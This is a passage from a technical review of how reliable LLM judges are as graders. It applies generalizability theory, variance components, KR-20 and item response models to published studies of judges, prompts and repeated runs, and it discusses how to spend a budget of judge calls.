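A variance of 4.136 would mean that judges' average scores typically lie two points from the overall average on a six-point scale, which few people would believe. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher can use that knowledge by stating beforehand which values are plausible, and the data then narrow the range. But the result is still imprecise if the starting assumption is vague. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate school lessons from transcripts under three prompting strategies, then analysed the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils learned. The median estimate of the prompts' share of the variance was 0.02, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.58.

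Hardy and Kim also calculated their reliability coefficients from the full range of plausible variance components rather than from the best estimates alone, a practice worth copying. Their relative coefficient was 0.66, give or take 0.02. It was precise despite the uncertainty about prompts because relative error excludes overall differences between prompts, as it does differences in judges' severity.

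### Short scales and yes-or-no verdicts

Everything so far treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced levels. But a judge may not use all the levels. In the study by Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o's average scores were all in the upper part of the 0–4 scale, so most scores probably fell within two or three levels. At the top of a scale, good and excellent reports get the same score, and the runs agree because the score cannot go higher.

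The alternative is a threshold model, which assumes that each report has a quality η on a continuous scale and that the judge's scale has cut-points τ_k. The chance that the report scores at least k is then the logistic function of η − τ_k. A judge that gives a 5 only to exceptionally good reports has a high cut-point for 5, so its strictness doesn't distort the estimate of quality. However, the resulting reliability is for the hidden quality, while most teams publish the average of the printed scores. Kishore therefore recommends using the ordinary analysis, publishing the distribution of scores, and checking the results with a threshold model, especially when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale.

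*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) explains that when a judge's final answer to a yes-or-no item is a majority vote, variance components are not enough to work out how accurate the vote is. A researcher also has to know how often the votes tie and whether the majority tends to be right. Suppose a judge answers "supported" on 70% of runs for a claim. The variance of its verdicts is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, whether or not a source supports the claim. But a majority vote over many runs would almost always be "supported", which is correct only if a source does support the claim.

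### A worked example

In place of reports, Kishore simulated scores for 120 written requests, each asking a professor for more time. In the simulation, three models grade every request five times under each of four wordings, on a scale from 0 to 5, which makes 7,200 scores. Kishore generated the scores from the score model itself, then rounded them to whole numbers and kept them within the scale.

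| Component | Estimate | If judges are random | If judges are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, σ²(p) | 1.089 | Signal | Signal |
| Prompts, σ²(q) | 0.053 | Error in level | Error in level |
| Models, σ²(j) | 0.077 | Error in level | Drops out |
| Response by prompt, σ²(pq) | 0.052 | Error in rank and level | Error in rank and level |
| Response by model, σ²(pj) | 0.154 | Error in rank and level | Signal |
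| Prompt by model, σ²(qj) | 0.009 | Error in level | Error in level |
| Three-way, σ²(pqj) | 0.072 | Error in rank and level | Error in rank and level |
| Runs and residual, σ²(r:pqj) | 0.108 | Error in rank and level | Error in rank and level |

For a single call, every n in the formulas is 1, so the components simply add up:

σ²(δ) = 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386

Eρ² = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74

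σ²(Δ) = 0.386 + 0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009 = 0.525

Φ = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.525) = 0.67

The standard error of one score is √0.525, or about 0.72 points.

Checking only whether repeated runs agreed would have suggested much higher reliability. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs had a median of 0.93 for the twelve combinations of model and prompt. A model's tendency to score a particular response high or low under a given prompt recurs on every run, so a comparison of runs counts it as signal. Counting the three variance components for this tendency as signal gives the same figure: (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/(1.367 + 0.108) = 0.93.

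"Signal" here means only what the graders share. Kishore built a reward for longer responses into the simulated model scores. Because all the models shared this reward, it increased σ²(p) and therefore both coefficients.

The next table applies the formulas to several schemes. The coefficients are Kishore's, and the standard errors follow from the components above.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per response | Eρ² | Φ | Standard error |
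|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.725 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.662 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.552 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.495 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.464 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.345 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.334 |

Five runs of one model barely help, because they reduce only the variance between runs (0.108). Four calls spread over two prompts and two models cost less and raise Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.88. With four prompts and three models, the relative error is 0.052/4 + 0.154/3 + 0.072/12 + 0.108/12, or 0.079, and Eρ² is 0.93. Running each of the twelve combinations five times instead of once would take 48 more calls per response and raise Eρ² by only 0.01.

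The standard error falls from about 0.72 points for a single call to about 0.35 for twelve. Suppose the pass mark is 3 and a response has a universe score of 3.5. If the errors are roughly normal, the score from a single call with a randomly chosen model and prompt would fall below the pass mark about a quarter of the time. The average of twelve calls would fall below it about 7% of the time.

### Treating the panel as fixed

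If the three models are the only ones of interest, their tendency to score particular responses higher or lower becomes part of the universe score. With four prompts and three models, this moves σ²(pj)/3, or 0.051, from the error variance to the universe-score variance, which becomes 1.140. The relative error variance falls to 0.028, and Eρ² rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The models' average severity no longer counts as error either, because every future score would come from the same three models. Φ therefore rises to 0.96, and the standard error falls to about 0.20.

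The scores and the disagreement between the models are the same as before. Brennan says that fixing a facet "narrows the universe of generalization", so the 0.98 describes only how well twelve calls estimate the scores these three models would give.

### Spending a budget of calls

Under these formulas, adding a new wording or a new judge is always at least as useful as repeating a run at the same price. Doubling the number of runs halves only the run component. Doubling the number of wordings also halves that component, because it doubles the number of calls, and it halves the components that involve wording as well. The pilot study still needs repeated runs to separate run-to-run noise from the three-way component.

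Choosing between judges and wordings requires the estimates. If every judge uses every wording, a fixed number of calls gives the smallest relative error when

n_j / n_q = σ²(pj) / σ²(pq)

In Kishore's data the ratio is 0.154/0.052, or about three judges per prompt. Four judges with one prompt would give an Eρ² of 0.89, slightly better than the 0.88 from two judges with two prompts. With twelve calls, six judges and two prompts would give 0.94 instead of 0.93. If the level of the scores matters, the calculation must include the severity components, and the best ratio falls to about 2.2.

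Once the pilot is over, it is even better to give each judge a different wording than to cross judges and wordings. If four judges each grade every report once, each with its own wording, all the error components are divided by four. With Kishore's components, Eρ² is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386/4), or 0.92, and the standard error is 0.36, nearly as good as twelve crossed calls with three judges. However, these scores can't separate a judge's strictness from the effect of its wording, so the components must come from an earlier crossed study. A missing call also does more harm, because that report's average then leaves out one judge's severity while the other reports' averages include it.

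Messing's safety benchmark shows the same diminishing returns with real judges, though it estimated the average score over 141 items rather than the score of each item. Using three prompts and three judges reduced the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls as a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions took 120 times as many calls as a single prompt and judge, and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

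Several conditions would change the allocation, including price. The ratio above assumes that all calls cost the same, but with long reports most of the cost is reading, and some providers charge less when a model rereads text it has just processed. Suppose each further call to the same judge costs a tenth of the first. For the price of three full calls, a team could use three judges with one wording each, which gives an Eρ² of 0.89, or two judges with six wordings each, which gives 0.92. At this discount, the extra wordings improve reliability more than a third judge does for the same money. Without the discount, two judges with six wordings each would cost four times as much as the three single calls.

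When the panel of judges is fixed, their disagreement about particular reports no longer counts as error. There is then no reason to add judges, and extra calls should go to new prompt wordings.

When the aim is to measure a system's average rather than grade single reports, adding new topics is usually the first priority. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed panel and a fixed number of judge calls, it is best to use each call on a fresh answer and rotate the judges. Having all K judges grade the same answer adds (K − 1)σ²_β/(nB) to the variance of the average, where σ²_β is the variance between answers to the same question, n is the number of questions and B is the number of calls per question. If a system's answers hardly vary, the two schemes are about equally good. The proof assumes that all judges cost the same. If one judge is much more expensive, it may be better to use it less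 often and accept a small bias towards the cheaper judges' severity.

Variance components estimated for one dimension, model version or type of report may not apply to another. A rubric with several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, therefore needs a separate calculation for each, and possibly a compromise between the resulting designs. In Messing's simulations, a D-study picked the most useful design change every time under the default settings, but the simulated data came from the same statistical model that the D-study assumes. Messing still recommends using the method as "a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule", because the results depend on which prompts and judges were in the pilot. If the pilot used three similar judges, the D-study may favour spending the budget on more prompt wordings, even though a fourth, quite different judge would have shown that judges were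 the larger source of error.

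## Reliability coefficients that depend on the reports being graded

Eρ² and Φ both divide universe-score variance by the sum of universe-score variance and error variance, so they rise when grading becomes more precise and also when the reports differ more in quality. A judge with an error variance of 0.4 has a coefficient of 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, on reports whose universe-score variance is 1.0, but 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, on reports whose universe-score variance is 0.2. The judge is equally precise in both cases, with a standard error of √0.4, or about 0.63 points.

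Measurement theorists call this effect range restriction. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* (Tighe, McManus and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates it by simulating 10,000 candidates for an exam with a reliability of 0.9. When every candidate took the exam twice, the two sets of marks correlated at 0.897. The 1,565 who passed the first time then took it a third time, and their second and third marks correlated at only 0.704. The standard error of measurement hardly changed, at 3.07 percentage points for all candidates and 3.18 for those who had passed.

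The same thing happens in a real qualification for British physicians, where only those who pass Part 1 can sit Part 2. Between late 2005 and 2008, Part 2 had a lower average reliability than Part 1 (0.83 against 0.91) but a smaller standard error (2.8 points against 3.3). By then, the examiners had lengthened Part 2 from about 150 questions to about 270, largely because its coefficient kept falling below the regulator's threshold of 0.8.

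### When all the reports are strong

Reports from strong research systems are like the candidates who passed Part 1, and their scores bunch in the upper part of the scale, as in the study by Fan and colleagues. Kishore's scheme of four prompts and three models had an Eρ² of 0.93 on simulated responses. If the variance between those responses had been 0.1 instead of 1.089, Eρ² would have been 0.56, or 0.21 for a single call. A team that grades each new generation of systems could therefore see its coefficient fall every time and wrongly blame the judge.

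This calculation assumes that the error stays the same, but the error often shrinks near the top of a scale, where scores have little room to differ. Teams should therefore publish the distribution of scores alongside the standard error.

A low coefficient is still a useful warning to anyone who wants to rank these particular reports. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, shows the same problem when ranking models. It used GPT-4o Mini to grade 200 outputs per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty in the models' average scores was small compared with the full range of those scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

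Adding weak reports raises the coefficient without making the judge any better at ranking the strong ones. In the first example, adding an equal number of reports that average two points lower would raise the variance from 0.2 to 1.2 and the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.75.

Two judges can therefore be compared fairly only if they grade the same reports, and even then the result may not hold for other material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

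### KR-20 and the missing judge

Some reliability coefficients need only one judge, one prompt and one round of grading, which makes them cheap. For yes-or-no checklists, the usual choice is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/s²]

Here K is the number of items, pᵢ is the share of responses that satisfy item i, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is about 0 if the items are unrelated, and rises towards 1 if responses that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others, because the total scores then vary more. The formula has no term for the judge, because only one judge supplied the verdicts.

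*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much KR-20 reveals about a judge. The study used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each question with its own ten-item checklist. Zhu built each answer from a random selection of the checklist statements and replaced about two thirds of the omitted statements with sentences that made a different claim on the same sub-topic. The correct verdict on every item was therefore known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only judge, returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

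The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the items in those answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore also have received 0.52, which would look mediocre if read as the judge's reliability.

The two KR-20 coefficients matched partly by coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.470, but the judge's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, so some answers gained several undeserved points. In the total scores, those points look like real differences in quality, which raises KR-20. Halo can inflate it in the same way. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to 0.074, so the study does not show that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

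Zhu then simulated sets of answers with different spreads in quality. At a spread of 0, every answer has a 50% chance of containing any given item. At a spread of 0.8, that chance ranges from 10% to 90% across answers. The table gives the average KR-20.

| Spread of quality | No judge errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
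| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the answers being graded. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate can get almost the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) if the second grades a more varied set.

### Two statistics that resemble pass-mark accuracy

A team that uses a pass mark wants to know how often the judge's decision is right. Two statistics seem to answer this without any correct labels. One is Φ(λ), a version of Φ for a pass mark λ:

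Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Φ(λ) rises as the pass mark moves away from the average score μ. With a variance of 0.2 between reports and an absolute error variance of 0.4, Φ(λ) is 0.33 when the pass mark equals the average and 0.91 when it is two points away. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances, not a probability, so an error can lower it without changing whether a report passes. For example, if the pass mark is 5 and a report that deserves 9 gets 7, the two-point error lowers Φ(λ).

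The other is Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which is the probability of a different event. Livingston and Lewis designed it for test-takers who have taken only one form of a test (*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, 1993). The researcher estimates how true scores are distributed, calculates how often each true score would lead to the right decision, and averages the results. For a checklist, an answer's true score is the share of items it would satisfy in a much larger set of possible items.

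Suppose an answer satisfies 60% of that larger set and the pass mark is five out of ten. It should pass, but it will satisfy four or fewer of ten randomly chosen items about 17% of the time. The method counts these failures as errors even if the judge grades every item correctly.

The table shows the difference on Zhu's 180 answers.

| Pass mark | Judge's decisions that were correct | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), correct labels | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, correct labels |
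|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

At a pass mark of five, a judge that made no mistakes would get a Φ(λ) of 0.543 and a Livingston–Lewis accuracy of 0.781, both lower than the real judge's figures. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is still appropriate when the team treats the checklist as a sample and wants to know whether a different set of items would lead to the same decision.

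### Error rates that describe the judge

Zhu recommends calculating every coefficient on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. If a perfect judge would get about the same value, the coefficient is of little use for assessing the real judge. Zhu also recommends publishing the number of answers and questions, the spread of the correct totals and the average correlation between items, so that readers can see what kind of material produced the coefficient.

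To describe the judge itself, a team can count its two kinds of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. On average this raised an answer's total by 0.46 items, so too many answers would pass. Counting errors by item also lets the team find which items to rewrite first, which a coefficient for the whole checklist would not. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

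A team without correct labels can still vary the wording of the prompt. Repeated runs of one wording are no substitute, because the judge may give identical scores each time, as it did on both runs of an earlier pilot with 20 answers. Zhu also simulated studies with three wordings and a judge whose scores change only with the wording. Φ ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90% of these studies, and this wide range supports Kishore's advice to use six to ten wordings.

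The algebra behind these objections applies to any judge that grades alone under one prompt, but the error rates come from one model and 13 questions. The answers also contained the checklist statements word for word, so the judge mostly had to recognise sentences. In a research report, the evidence for one item may be spread over several sections, and the error rates could be very different. If the 30 answers without usable output are counted as wrong decisions, accuracy at a pass mark of five falls from 0.928 to 0.795.

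The comparison with correct labels is also harder to make for real reports, because experts have to supply the labels, and they make mistakes and disagree. A coefficient calculated from their labels would include those errors, so it would only approximate a perfect judge's coefficient.

### Item response models of judges

Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, offers another way to study judges. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges four versions of each grading prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a threshold model to each judge's scores:

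P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_p(θ − β_pk)])

The quality of a response, θ, is the same under all four versions. Each version p has its own cut-points β_pk and α_p, which measures how sharply the version separates good responses from bad ones. Choi and colleagues derive two statistics from the model. C_V measures how much the versions differ in the spread of quality among responses with the same score, and they accept values below 0.1. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values above 0.7 and take a low value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

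The method detects when trivial edits to the prompt change how a judge uses the scale, which common statistics miss. On six measures of image quality, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 0.91 on McDonald's ω, a standard measure of internal consistency. But its C_V was 1.00 or more on all six, at least ten times the limit.

Zhu accepts that varying the prompt gives information about the judge, but objects to treating a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a lack of capability. The same judge will get a lower value on responses that are more alike. Choi and colleagues fix the scale of θ by assuming a standard normal distribution, but the coefficient still depends on which responses are graded. This scale expresses quality in units of the sample's spread, so the same amount of noise looks larger when the responses are similar.

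Choi and colleagues' own results suggest that low marginal reliability isn't always the judge model's fault. All seven judges had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when they rated whether dialogue replies were understandable, but they mostly exceeded 0.7 on other qualities of the same replies. The yes-or-no scale or a shortage of unintelligible replies seems a likelier cause than seven incapable models. For naturalness, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised every judge to at least 0.91. Choi and colleagues also suggest changing the scale when marginal reliability is low, which fits poorly with blaming the model.

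All seven judges graded the same responses, so differences between them cannot come from the material alone. But the judge with the higher marginal reliability may not be the better one. For the factual consistency of summaries, the four judges with marginal reliability below 0.7 had correlations with human ratings of 0.65 to 0.75, while the three above 0.7 had correlations of 0.55 to 0.67. A cut-off at 0.7 would have rejected the three judges that agreed best with people. One possible reason is that most of the summaries were accurate, so a judge that correctly gave nearly all of them top marks provided little information for ranking them.

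Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a similar gap with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each text, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each dimension on one scale. They fitted it separately to ratings of 1,600 summaries by 17 models and by eight people. The models' ratings separated the summaries with a reliability of 0.948 and the people's with a reliability of 0.859, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The larger number of models probably accounts for some of their higher reliability. When they used only the seven largest models and the three expert raters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69, so the choice of raters explains much but not all of the disagreement.

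Item response models can also help a team decide which verdicts to check. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates a panel's underlying preference between two answers, then calculates a risk score from how divided the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the others would predict, and how much the verdict changes when the answer order or rubric changes. In a test on chatbot answers, the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 34.3% of all items but on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. A team could send the riskier half to human graders, but it would still need correct labels to measure either error rate.

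### Matching the statistic to the question

The table below extends one that Zhu published.

| Question | Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Would other judges or wordings rank these reports in the same order? | Eρ², with the variance between reports | Several judges and wordings |
| How many points could one report's score be off? | Absolute standard error, with the distribution of scores | Several judges and wordings |
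| Do the judge's scores depend on the wording of the prompt? | Variance components for wording | Several wordings |
| How often is the judge's pass or fail correct? | Accuracy against correct labels | Correct labels |
| Which mistakes does the judge make, and on which items? | False-accept and false-reject rates for each item | Correct labels |
| How large is the error compared with the reports' distances from the pass mark? | Φ(λ) | Scores on several items, or from several judges or wordings |
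| Do the checklist items rank the reports consistently? | KR-20 | One set of verdicts |
| Would a pass or fail survive another sample of checklist items? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | One set of verdicts |
| Which verdicts should people check first? | The risk score of Ba and colleagues | Verdict probabilities from a panel of judges |

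## How much judges, prompts and repeated runs change the score

Several teams have measured how much judges, prompts and repeated runs contribute to the variation in scores. The choice of judge usually contributes most, but its published share ranges from under 1% to over 94%. Much of that range arises because the studies report percentages of different totals, so readers have to convert the figures before comparing them.

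### Twelve judges on 977 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays, but the twelfth model's provider had cut off access to it by then. Each model graded each of its essays three times at a temperature of 0.7. The Portuguese essays receive 0 to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1,000.

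| Source of variation in the Portuguese totals | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judges' severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The D-study formulas convert these components into reliability figures. For a single call to a randomly chosen judge, Eρ² is 0.72, Φ is 0.60 and the standard error is 98 points. Running that judge three times lowers the standard error only to 92 points, while running three judges once each lowers it to 57.

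Sunkavalli also reports a dependability of at least 0.80 for nine of the judges after one run and for the other three after two runs. Those figures are higher because their error term includes only run-to-run variation.

The percentages depend on the sample, since Sunkavalli selected essays by human score and used only eight topics. The table has no row for prompt wording because every judge used the same Portuguese prompt.

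### Shares of one score and shares of an average

Messing analysed AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that tests whether chatbots' answers are safe. Three judges rated 141 answers that four models wrote in response to 36 test prompts. The study also varied the wording of the grading prompt and the temperature, and repeated the runs. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in ratings, differences between answers in the same hazard category for 20.8%, the interaction of answer and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction of wording and judge for 12.4%. Wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

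Messing's 43.8% for judges can't be compared directly with Sunkavalli's 16.7% because the two percentages have different denominators. Sunkavalli divides up the variance of a single score, while Messing divides up the variance of an average over all 141 answers. Averaging shrinks the variance from answers and runs, but not the variance from the judges' severity, because the same three judges rated every answer.

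If one judge grades all 977 essays once and a researcher reports the average score, the variance from essays falls to 13,716/977, or 14, and the variance from the eight topics falls to 836/8, or about 105. The variance from judge severity stays at 4,048 because the same judge grades every essay. Severity therefore makes up about 96% of the total variance, up from 16.7% before averaging.

A source of noise that barely affects an average can still change single scores a lot. Runs contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average in Messing's breakdown, but they were a large source of variation in ratings of individual answers. An editor deciding about one report therefore needs the variance components for single scores, while a developer comparing systems' averages needs shares like Messing's.

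In Messing's study, the three components that involve judges account for 73% of the variance. Removing any one judge leaves that share between 68% and 83%, so the result does not depend on a single unusual judge. Most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases, since the judges rated 94% of the answers safe and differed mainly over whether a refusal was adequate.

### Judges that disagree about which texts are better

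Differences in severity would be easy to correct if they were the only problem. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a different pattern in 120 short texts from an Advanced Placement exam in Chinese. Thirty college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every text from 0 to 6. The models first received the official rubric and examples with their scores.

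| Eρ² | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, one task | 0.566 | 0.535 | 0.392 | 0.289 |
| Two raters, two tasks | 0.755 | 0.719 | 0.646 | 0.514 |
| One rater, one task, never changing the task | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.540 | 0.651 |

The values in the last row, which correspond to the correlation between two raters on the same task, are much higher than those in the first row, as in Brennan's data. The gap is widest for models grading emails (0.651 against 0.289). In the models' scores, the variance in students' relative performance from one email to the other (0.433) was larger than the variance between students overall (0.345).

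The models were less reliable than the humans mainly because they disagreed more about which texts were better. For emails, the combined variance from this disagreement and random noise was 0.396 for models and 0.088 for humans. The models' strictness also varied by email task, with a variance of 0.188. A model that was harsh on one task could be lenient on the other, and the estimated variance in the models' overall severity was zero.

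Mixing human and model raters improved reliability in some combinations. One human and two models were more reliable than three models, especially for emails. But for emails, one human and two models were less reliable than one human and one model, because each rater had equal weight and adding the second model cut the human's weight from a half to a third. Under the formula, the reliability coefficient could not have fallen if the human had kept half the weight.

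With only 30 students and two human raters, these estimates are imprecise. The models are also several generations old, and current ones may agree with each other more.

### What rotating the judges removes

In their work on round-robin judging, Zhu and colleagues provide components for newer models. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and played the therapist in 50 simulated counselling sessions from the MindEval benchmark. The same models then judged all the answers and sessions.

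The figures for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench show where the gain from rotation comes from. The variance in severity between judges is 0.503, the variance between Llama's answers to the same question is 0.238, and the residual variance, which includes differences between judges that are specific to particular answers, is 1.130. Suppose a team has a budget of 400 judge calls, five for each of the 80 questions. The table gives the standard error of Llama's average score on the 10-point scale, leaving out the error from the choice of questions.

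| Use of the 400 calls | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One judge, picked at random, grades five answers per question | 0.71 |
| All five judges grade one answer per question | 0.08 |
| A randomly picked judge for each of five answers per question | 0.07 |
| Five judges take turns on five answers per question | 0.06 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Rotating judges instead of picking them at random cuts the variance by a further 27%, and by up to about 40% for the other models. Rotation also affects rankings more than the small differences in standard error might suggest. On MT-Bench, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 33% of resamples with random judges and in 20% with rotation.

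Rotation made no difference to the ranking on MindEval. A single judge picked a different top model in 20% of resamples, while every scheme with several judges picked the same model every time. The models differed more clearly there, and four of the five judges ranked them identically.

### The studies on a common scale

Three of these studies published enough detail to calculate how much of the variance in a single score comes from each source. In the table below, severity includes a judge's strictness on a particular topic or task. The last column combines judges' views of particular texts with run-to-run noise, because only Sunkavalli's design can separate them.

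| Scores | Differences between texts | Severity | Judges' views of particular texts, and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Chinese stories, models, Song and colleagues | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese emails, models, same study | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| Chinese stories, humans, same study | 68% | 13% | 18% |
| Chinese emails, humans, same study | 79% | 9% | 12% |
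| MT-Bench answers, Zhu and colleagues | 24–44% | 18–29% | 35–50% |
| MindEval sessions, same study | 3–17% | 32–73% | 18–51% |

In the two studies of student writing, 40% to 50% of the variance in models' scores came from sources other than differences between the texts. For the human raters, the share was 21% to 32%. Differences between texts account for the smallest shares of variance in the two benchmarks, partly because Zhu and colleagues analysed each writing model separately, and texts from one model tend to be similar in quality.

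The last column is at least as large as severity in every row except some of the MindEval rows, so a team could correct every judge's average perfectly and still have a large error.

In the benchmark *MÖVE*, three judges from different providers scored 200 outputs on each of several measures, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. Their rank correlations were almost the same as their alphas, so differences in strictness alone do not explain the disagreement. Some of it may arise because the judges define a measure differently. On faithfulness to a source, GPT-4o Mini rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer. GPT-4o Mini would therefore take more points off a report that draws many inferences than off one that stays close to its sources.

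### When prompt wording matters

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning usually has little effect on the average score, as Messing's figure of less than 0.5% suggests. The effect on a particular judge can be much larger. The 12.4% for the interaction of wording and judge means that the same wording may make one judge stricter and another more lenient. Averaging over several judges partly cancels these shifts, which a team with only one judge cannot do.

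Random noise is easy to mistake for sensitivity to wording, so Bellibatlu and colleagues send each item to a judge four times, twice under each of two wordings. They compare how often the judge agrees with itself under the same wording and across wordings, and use the difference to measure the effect of wording. If a judge repeats its verdict 96% of the time under the same wording and 88% of the time across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by eight percentage points.

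The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very noisy. A judge that agrees with itself only 60% of the time has little agreement left to lose, so the subtraction might show a drop of only two points. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the result if a judge's agreement with itself is below 0.90.

Of the study's four tasks, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 was the most sensitive to wording. The effect was about three times as large as in the next most sensitive task, and it was still the largest after the researchers collapsed the five ratings into two. Most judges of long reports use such graded scales, so this result is more relevant to them than the smaller effects on yes-or-no and pairwise verdicts.

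The effect of rewording a prompt can also depend on the language. Sunkavalli had the judges grade some of the essays again with a rewritten rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. In English the correlation was 0.56, so a judge that was relatively strict under one prompt could be relatively lenient under the other.

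### Larger changes to the prompt

Changing the judging method is a bigger intervention than rewording the prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares nine strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, showing scored examples or translating the instructions into the language of the text. Four open-weight judges produced more than a million scores across 27 languages. The table shows each factor's share of the total squared variation in scores (eta squared).

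| Task | Judge | Strategy | Judge by strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 8.7% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Summaries | 43.8% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Question answering | 25.1% | 5.9% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics | 22.2% | 3.6% | 29.7% |
| Translation | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The interaction between judge and strategy is larger than the effect of strategy in every row, so how well a strategy works with one judge does not reliably predict how well it will work with another. For example, translating the instructions raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 on the same texts.

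Two features of the study probably inflate these shares. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, which tend to be good, so the judges had little difference in quality to detect. The exception is the large translation dataset, which contains machine translations of varying quality. When Mehrabi and colleagues left it out, the judge's share for translation rose from 0.6% to 4.8% and the interaction from 1.7% to 11.4%. Some of the interaction also comes from Gemma 3's reaction to the plainest prompt, under which it gave unusually low scores, averaging 2.29 for question answering. Its scores were much closer to the other judges' under the remaining prompting strategies.

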